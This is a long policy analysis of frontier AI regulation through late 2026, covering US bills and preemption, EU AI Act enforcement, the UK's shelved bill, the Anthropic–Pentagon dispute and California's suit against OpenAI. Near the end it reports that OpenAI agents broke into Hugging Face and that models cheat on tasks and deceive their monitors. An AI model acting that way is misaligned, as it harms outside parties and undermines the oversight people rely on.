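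Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason magazine argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that existing systems already have the precursor traits. The bill has almost no chance of becoming law under Trump, but it may make audits and emergency powers look moderate. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI as a priority for the next Congress.

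The table compares the measures that would set duties for developers. It leaves out the moratorium and the December 2025 order, which targeted states, and the Sanders and Casar bill, which is mainly a prohibition.

| Measure | Companies covered | Testing | Incident reporting | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | By the developer, with a yearly outside audit | Within 72 hours | 10% of training computing cost, then 30% | Ban on unreasonably risky releases; court orders | None outside California |
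| SB 53 | Main duties above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | By the developer | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | None | Overrides recent city and county rules |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | By the developer | Within 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Ban on unreasonably risky releases | None outside New York |
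| RAISE Act, as amended | Main duties above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | By the developer | Within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | None | None outside New York |
| June 2026 draft | Main duties above $500 million in revenue | Checked by licensed verifiers | Same deadlines as SB 53 | $1 million a day | Court orders against violations | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
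| FRONTIER Act, July text | Three levels, starting at 10^26 operations | Yearly outside audit; licensed verifiers for the largest | Required | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Suspension for 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | Permanently overrides laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate draft, as reported | Developers of the most advanced models | Senators disagree about who tests | No published terms | No published terms | Government could block a release | Overrides state AI laws |
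| SAFE AI Act outline | Frontier developers | Outside check | Required | Civil penalties | Emergency power | States may go further |

In the states, the final laws were weaker than the bills that legislators first passed, but federal proposals have become stricter. In mid-2025 the main proposal in Congress was to suspend state laws without replacing them. Every major safety bill since June 2026 includes or considers outside testing, and the later ones would let the government stop a model. Trahan, Subramanyam and Beyer all pointed to new evidence of danger, and officials who were honestly unsure about the risk would respond to such evidence this way. The companies' lobbying budgets were growing at the same time, so lobbying evidently did not prevent stricter proposals, though it may still prevent a stricter law.

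### One national standard or fifty

One argument for a national standard is that developers release the same model in every state at once, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, and voters elsewhere have no say. Companies also have to track different definitions and deadlines, and lawyers in each state can interpret the same words differently. Roll Call reported that Trahan's office argued that standards for transparency and audits "can be better implemented at the federal level". This seems right in one important respect for frontier models, because federal testers can use classified information about weapons and hacking, which no state can match.

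Conflict between state laws is a weaker argument here than it is for AI in hiring or medicine, where states have taken very different approaches. The frontier laws in California and New York are deliberately similar. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours when a life is in danger, meets both states' deadlines. The extra work might occupy a few lawyers at a company with billions of dollars in revenue. The laws would conflict only if one state required something that another prohibited, such as publishing a test result.

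The Constitution doesn't clearly rule out state regulation of this kind either. Companies sometimes argue that states may not burden interstate commerce by regulating a national product. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law setting standards for pork sold in the state, even though almost all of that pork comes from farms elsewhere.

Opponents of preemption worry most about being left with a weak federal law. Carson told Roll Call that state legislators had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled. If Congress permanently overrode the states and then failed to update its own law, nobody could respond to a new danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a state could not fill a gap in coverage by setting a lower computing threshold. The bill does answer one common objection, that a friendly administration could stop enforcing the federal law, by letting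 state attorneys general sue for penalties too.

The bill could also leave a regulatory gap in its first year. It gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a safety framework and arrange their first audit. If the preemption took effect immediately, California could no longer enforce its own framework requirement during that year, and developers would have no equivalent federal duty. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it begins.

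A federal minimum would provide most of the benefits of a national standard. The federal government would gain its testing and emergency powers, and companies would have one set of basic duties, while states could still respond to problems that Congress had missed. But companies would lose the assurance that no state could require more, which seems to be a large part of what they want from preemption.

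The best argument for accepting preemption is political. Trump has repeatedly asked Congress to override state laws and can veto a bill that doesn't. Some Republicans will vote for federal safety duties only if the states give something up. As written, the FRONTIER Act would strengthen the rules for the biggest developers by replacing SB 53 with audits, larger fines and emergency powers. It would be a bad trade if the new office had no staff, or if the final bill kept the preemption and lost the audits. Supporters of safety rules therefore have reason to watch the audits and the office's budget at least as closely as the preemption clause.

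### Where the measures stand in December 2026

SB 53 is in force, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted its frontier law. Trump's order against state laws has not displaced any of the three.

No federal safety bill for frontier developers has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, the same day as the SAFE AI Act outline, and promised the full text later. In the Senate, Cruz cancelled a committee vote scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The negotiators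 had published no text when Stan reported on their draft. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has not passed either chamber.

Any bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control. House Democratic leaders opposed the June draft, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, so a permanent override of state law will be harder to pass in January than it was in July. Trump could still veto any bill that lets states set stricter rules.

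## Whether safety rules gave way in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has passed binding duties for frontier developers, which the US Congress has not done. These duties have applied since August 2025, and a July 2026 amendment that many people describe as a delay to the AI Act did not postpone them. In 2024, the United Kingdom promised a law for the same few companies, but it still has not introduced a bill.

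### How general-purpose models came into the AI Act

The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI rather than models. Companies selling AI for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, would have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The developer of a model like OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could use for almost anything, would have no duties of its own. In 2022 the national governments in the Council began discussing whether to extend some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems.

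In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in which it argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, even if customers might use it in high-risk ways. TIME obtained the paper and published it the following June. In October 2022 the Biden administration also sent a paper to European governments, in which it warned that duties on the makers of general-purpose systems could be very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet. American pressure on this part of the law therefore began before Trump's second term.

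The text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and TIME attributed this to lobbying by OpenAI. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments. The lobbying was at most a partial success, because the Parliament also added separate duties for "foundation models", which ChatGPT had by then made famous.

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those duties. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without penalties. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that their governments hoped would compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group that tracks lobbying, held the two companies largely responsible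 for the governments' position. It also counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, replied to critics that the act had begun as a product safety law and should regulate products, not the models inside them.

Mensch's position was close to the Commission's own 2021 proposal, so an official could have agreed with him without being lobbied. The three governments also badly wanted a European rival to the American developers. Lobbying is very hard to separate from concern for competitiveness here, because each start-up's best argument was that its government needed it to succeed.

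The three governments lost on the main point. Under the deal that negotiators reached in December 2023, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The details were more favourable to European companies. The deal exempted open-source models from some of the documentation duties, and the threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations in training, covered GPT-4 but not Mistral's models at the time.

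### The code of practice

The AI Act only outlines the duties for general-purpose models. A code of practice, which companies can choose to sign, explains how to fulfil them. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted it from autumn 2024 to July 2025 with comments from nearly 1,000 participants.

The Commission's AI Office invited model developers to separate workshops with the experts, while civil society groups mostly took part in large online meetings, where participants voted on which questions the experts should answer. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, complained about this in April 2025. The Commission's plan for the drafting had promised everyone minutes of the workshops and explained that the code was addressed mainly to developers. That is a fair reason to hold technical meetings with developers, but it doesn't explain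 why their critics couldn't have had workshops too.

Drafts of the code moved in the companies' direction. The second draft, from December 2024, put large-scale illegal discrimination on the list of risks that developers of the most capable models must assess. The third, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they might consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act called this kind of reinterpretation dangerous and undemocratic. There is a reasonable argument for the change, since the act defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models, and a hiring program can discriminate without using such a model. The final code still requires developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

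The change to the rules on outside evaluation is the more worrying one for catastrophic risk. Under the final code, a developer may skip outside evaluation if its new model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could apply often.

The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission in April 2025 to oppose the code, according to Bloomberg. The Commission published the final version on 10 July, about ten weeks late. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code went far beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that they do.

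### The calls to postpone the law

On 3 July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the duties for high-risk systems, due to start in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, due to start within a month. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the next day.

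In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, made a narrower request than the companies had. Draghi, who had written an influential report on why Europe's economy was falling behind, asked the Commission to pause the high-risk stage of the act until it understood the drawbacks. Two months later the Commission proposed a delay that resembled Draghi's request much more than the companies' letter.

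### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Commission published its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The final regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. The legal news service Mondaq reported that negotiators had hoped for a deal in April but disagreed about AI in products such as machinery, which other EU safety laws already cover.

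| Duty or power | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale; otherwise unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
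| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI for sexual images of people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

A company that trains a frontier model therefore got no extra time to meet its safety duties, while a bank that buys a system to score borrowers got 16 more months. A company can have both kinds of duty. If OpenAI sold a hiring tool, for example, the delay would apply only to the tool.

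The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened a duty that was already in force. Since February 2025, companies had been obliged to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they must only take measures to support that understanding. An independent online guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, nevertheless concludes that legislators rolled back nothing already in force. The official text also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so AI that only improves a machine's performance or convenience no longer counts as high-risk on that ground.

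The final law is firmer than the proposal in some respects. The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to apply once technical standards were complete, or in 2027 and 2028 at the latest. Legislators made those dates fixed instead. They also added the two bans and gave the AI Office a larger enforcement role, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

### Four explanations for the delay

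The official reason is that European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the standards that give companies a recognised way to show that a high-risk system complies. The European Parliament and Council also blamed national governments for being slow to set up the necessary authorities and procedures. Governments had indeed been slow. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of a single contact point for enforcement, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026).

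Late standards are a good reason to postpone a deadline, but they don't explain the weaker training duty or the narrower definition of a safety component. For those changes, legislators cited the burden on companies, especially small ones, and the need for clarity. Concern for European competitiveness explains them better. It also explains why legislators delayed the rules for high-risk uses, where Europe has thousands of manufacturers, banks and hospitals, but not those for frontier models, where it has few developers besides Mistral.

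Companies clearly lobbied for delay as well. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the members of the main European committee on AI standards came from companies and consultancies. If those members slowed the work on purpose, the official reason for the delay would itself be a product of lobbying, but the group's count doesn't show that they did. The companies wanted a two-year delay for both sets of duties but got at most 16 months for one of them.

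The Trump administration put heavy pressure on the EU. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told European leaders in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. In August, Trump threatened tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Shortly before the Commission published the Omnibus, a senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the administration about adjusting the AI Act. The Commission has insisted that Europe makes its own digital laws.

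The official's remark is good evidence that American views reached the people writing the proposal. But if Washington had determined its content, the duties for general-purpose models should have been the first to be weakened or delayed, since most of the companies they bind are American. Legislators kept those duties on schedule and gave the office that enforces them more power. So American pressure probably made a delay easier to propose, while European industry's complaints and the missing standards had more influence on what the Commission delayed.

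### What the AI Office has enforced

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and fell into two groups, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

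Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, Yicai reported. On 11 September, Regnier told journalists it was high time for developers "to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

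In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories asked EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary, which suggests that the Commission had not yet gone beyond asking questions. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare, such as how much computing power they used.

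Four months without a fine is weak evidence of leniency. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, the Commission took more than two years to issue its first fine, €120 million against Musk's platform X in December 2025. The case also shows that enforcement can have consequences for officials. Within weeks of the fine, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the law, from entering the country. An official considering a fine against an American AI developer will remember this even if the company does no lobbying.

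*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported complaints in October about the pace of the Commission's enforcement, which critics think is too slow, and the resources behind it. A better test will come when a developer gives an incomplete answer, because the Commission will then have to choose between imposing a penalty and sending another letter.

### The British bill that never came

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won in July. Two weeks later, in the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would come the following year. It would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and make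 the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) independent of ministers.

The bill was then delayed twice. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned to publish it before Christmas but now wouldn't do so before the summer. Labour sources told the paper that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and worried about putting off AI companies. The government said it was still committed to legislation and was refining its proposals. In June Kyle postponed the bill to the next parliamentary session, at least a year away, so that it could also cover copyright. This reason is plausible, because ministers had just spent months fighting the House of Lords over whether developers could train on copyrighted work without permission, but it doesn't explain why rules on testing a few frontier models had to wait for a settlement with musicians and publishers.

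The government has introduced neither the short bill nor the wider one. Under the definition used for the American cases, never introducing a bill is a weaker case of giving way than repealing a law. But this is a stronger case than most failed bills, because the government had promised voters a bill and, with its large majority, could have passed one.

British ministers were courting both Washington and the companies during these months. In February 2025 the UK joined the US in refusing to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The government denied following Trump's lead and said the text was too vague on global governance and national security. Over the next few months it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The OpenAI agreement covered possible investment in British data centres and sharing information with the institute that tests the company's models.

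In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement whose aims included promoting "pro-innovation" AI policy. At the same time, American technology companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The deal came too late to have caused the earlier postponements, although ministers may already have had a similar agreement in mind. No published document shows that Britain traded the bill for investment. If it did, it gained little from the US government, which suspended the deal three months later in a dispute over food standards and Britain's tax on digital services.

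### Access to models as a reason not to legislate

British ministers' language became tougher after the AI incidents of summer 2026. In September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). A government spokesperson told Business Quarter that nobody should assume the existing framework would always be enough (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

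On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that was already before Parliament. The amendment would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with the details left to later regulations and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly and objects to it. On Smith's reading, a developer anywhere in the world could become a "critical supplier" if, say, a British energy company relied on its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and impose sanctions if it refused. If Smith is right, the government was asking for a good part of the power it had promised in 2024, in a bill where few people would think to look for it. The power would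 still be narrower than one under a frontier AI law, because it would depend on who uses the model.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had a Labour majority, wanted stronger AI safety policy. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, listed ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to see models, require incident reports or halt a release. The committee also thought safety was good for growth, because people won't adopt AI they don't trust.

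In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a frontier AI law. He spoke at the end of a week in which MI6, the foreign intelligence service, and the prime minister had warned about AI, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026). Reynolds argued that a law that made Britain lose access to the frontier models, developed first in the US and then in China, would be "counterproductive". He also said that no country could deal with the matter with its own law, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026).

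The fear of losing access is reasonable, but Reynolds seems to exaggerate it, judging by the available figures. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no frontier law, so something else must have caused its 7 percent, perhaps data protection rules or companies' habit of treating Britain as part of the European market. Even if the AI Act caused the whole difference between the two figures, it affected only 4 percent of releases. Britain, with 70 million people, has less bargaining power than the EU, with 450 million, so a British law might lead developers to delay or withhold more releases. The effect would also depend on the law, since a long wait for approval before release might drive developers away, while an obligation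 to report incidents gives them little reason to leave.

Britain's voluntary system doesn't guarantee access either. Narayan (2026) said in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to keep the AI Security Institute's access to models before release. That access evidently depends on the US government as well as the companies. A minister who expects to ask both for access to the next model has a strong reason not to annoy either, which may explain the missing bill better than the promised data centres do.

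### What the European cases add

In the United States, officials who are lenient with frontier developers may be protecting share prices, trying to beat China or both, because the companies are American. Britain has no frontier developer of its own, but its government still shelved the bill, so structural power can work without a domestic AI sector to protect. British officials feared losing investment, as the theory predicts, but they also feared losing access to the AI itself, which they need for cyber defence and hope will raise productivity.

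The same developers lobbied in Brussels and London, and the same US administration put pressure on both, but the duties for frontier models survived in Brussels, where a strict law already existed. Part of the reason is procedural. The Commission would have had to propose a delay, and the Parliament and most national governments would have had to agree to it before August 2025, whereas British ministers could avoid imposing such duties by not acting. This fits the finding of *Lobbying and Policy Change* that existing policy is hard to change, whichever side has more money, and it suggests that companies gain most from lobbying before a law passes.

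The European law also provides evidence on whether binding safety duties will drive frontier developers away, a question American officials can only argue about. After more than a year of those duties, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still sell their models in the EU, and all three signed the code. Developers could still leave if the Commission starts ordering changes to models, which it has had the power to do only since August.

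## Protecting the sector, favouring particular firms and acting against them

In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and California sued OpenAI. Neither would have happened if officials only wanted to protect AI companies. Officials can be lenient with the industry as a whole while helping some companies and punishing others, and different evidence is needed to show each of these patterns.

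### Leniency, favour and coercion

Suppose two developers release models without running the safety tests they had promised. Officials who want to protect the sector will penalise neither. Officials who favour particular firms will penalise only the company with worse political connections, and officials enforcing safety will penalise both. An official might also coerce a company without any safety failure, for example by threatening it because it refused to sign a government contract and dropping the threat once it signs.

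If economic weight protects every developer, a company's treatment shouldn't depend on its politics. If favour matters more, companies that behave alike should fare differently, with donors and friends of the president doing better. If the government is coercing a company, the penalty should follow a refusal, go further than the official reason requires, and end when the company gives in.

A government can also coerce one developer while protecting the sector. David Sacks argued against bailouts on the grounds that other frontier companies would replace one that failed. By the same reasoning, punishing a single company need not do much harm to the sector. If officials drive customers away from Anthropic, many will buy from OpenAI or Google instead, and total investment in AI may hardly change.

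### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive hacking and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets by themselves.

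In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

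This account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which Judge Rita Lin wrote after reading the government's records and the two sides' emails. In an earlier ruling, quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, she noted that the government had never applied the label to an American company. She wrote that Trump's order was so broad that it would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

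### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws. The older one, section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified networks. The newer law, section 4713, dates from 2018 and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Challenges to designations under the newer law must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treats the two laws as separate authorities for separate designations.

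| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Decision | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Why it thought the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
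| Whether the company had a fair chance to respond | No | Yes |

Much of the conflict between the rulings comes from the different laws they apply. Anthropic can fall under a law about "any person" without falling under one about adversaries. As a result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but can't forbid those contractors from using Claude elsewhere. Lin's earlier injunction against the wider bans was still in force after the September ruling, according to 杨's *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese news report.

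The courts disagree more directly about motive. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted that the US Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but found that this advocacy had not caused the designation. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument, which rests on timing. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a contract and asked for more of its services even though the company had called for limits on AI for years, and Hegseth acted only when the negotiations failed.

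Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same dates. The two restrictions had always been in the contract and had worried no one, and the private negotiations were polite. The threats began only after the dispute had reached the newspapers. Pentagon officials also wrote, in a four-page justification produced after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban, that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

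Lin's explanation accounts for more of the evidence, because a contract dispute alone doesn't explain why an official assessing a technical risk would count press statements against the supplier. But the refusal and the criticism came at almost the same time, and Amodei's public statement was both. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) points out that punishing a company for refusing to do something is not automatically punishing its speech, but that officials who denounce its "rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" suggest that speech was part of the reason.

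### Coercion or a customer's choice

The Pentagon's concern was reasonable, because commanders need to know before an operation whether their software will work, and developers train models to refuse some requests. The appeals judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that there had been a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation.

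Lin's order makes such incidents look less serious. A health agency got refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, but before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only specific reason.

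Lawfare points out that the government needed no extraordinary powers to stop buying from a supplier it distrusted. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Hegseth's ban went much further, since a company could have lost its military contracts for using Claude in a customer service chatbot. His alternative threat also contradicted the official reason, because it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the designation, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's justification emailed Amodei new contract wording and said, "I think we are very close here."

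The penalty followed a refusal, it was broader than the stated problem, and officials kept negotiating as if Anthropic could still settle the matter by signing, as we would expect if the government was using the penalty to coerce the company. The one piece of contrary evidence is that the government told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly change a model whatever the contract said, in which case signing would not have removed the risk. That stated fear is hard to reconcile with the email, or with the National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

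The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions that the company had adopted for reasons of safety and principle, so this was not a case of safety enforcement. No safety rule was relaxed either, because the restrictions were contract terms rather than legal duties.

Some evidence also suggests that the government favoured OpenAI, which announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported regulation and had kept to its restrictions. OpenAI's president, by contrast, had donated heavily to a pro-Trump super PAC. However, an impartial buyer would also have chosen OpenAI if it offered terms that Anthropic refused.

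The restrictions of June 2026 are a better comparison, because the government then held back both companies' new models. OpenAI's were held back despite its friendly relations with the government, which is evidence against simple favouritism. But the government imposed a binding export control on Anthropic and made only a request to OpenAI. The difference may reflect politics, or it may be that officials had already dealt with the problem once before they turned to OpenAI.

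On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (a rehearing en banc). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had concluded that the law didn't authorise the designation. The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would. The prediction rests on a small sample of three cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive branch.

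### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint accuses the company of testing experimental technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports the suit's two main claims: that OpenAI deceived people with its promises about safety, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger or obstruct the whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and hand over any profits from the risky ones. The order to change practices matters more, because an internal test earns no revenue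 and any profits would be hard to trace to it.

This is the clearest example of a government enforcing safety against a frontier developer. It started with a harmful event, it targets the company responsible, and the remedy addresses the cause. The nuisance claim rests on general law rather than on SB 53, so legislators did not have to foresee agents breaking into another company. But enforcing general law can be very slow. Local governments in California sued paint manufacturers in 2000 over lead in old houses, also as a public nuisance, and the companies settled in 2019.

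OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found in its models. That is partly fair, because the complaint describes models that cheat on tasks and deceive their monitors, and other companies have reported similar behaviour. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. OpenAI's claim of unequal treatment would be much stronger if another developer's agents did the same and Bonta took no action.

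Bonta is an elected Democrat who may benefit politically from suing an unpopular technology company. That doesn't make the suit a punishment for OpenAI's views, because political ambition can also lead an official to enforce the law, and nothing in the reported complaint depends on what the company has said about regulation.

The theory of structural power implies that Bonta would have been more cautious about suing OpenAI. The company has its headquarters in San Francisco, and Governor Newsom had mentioned the state's AI companies when he vetoed SB 1047. Bonta himself had taken OpenAI's location into account in October 2025, when he agreed not to oppose its conversion to a more conventional business after it made commitments on safety and promised to stay in California. He sued the company after the break-in, which probably changed what he thought he could gain from leniency.

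### Federal subpoenas and local ballots

The Federal Trade Commission's civil subpoenas of October 2026 are harder to classify, because the commission enforces both consumer protection and competition law. A civil subpoena requires the recipient to produce documents or answer questions, but it is not an accusation of breaking the law. It can be the first step towards enforcing a company's safety promises, or part of an inquiry into deals between competitors. Such an inquiry would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

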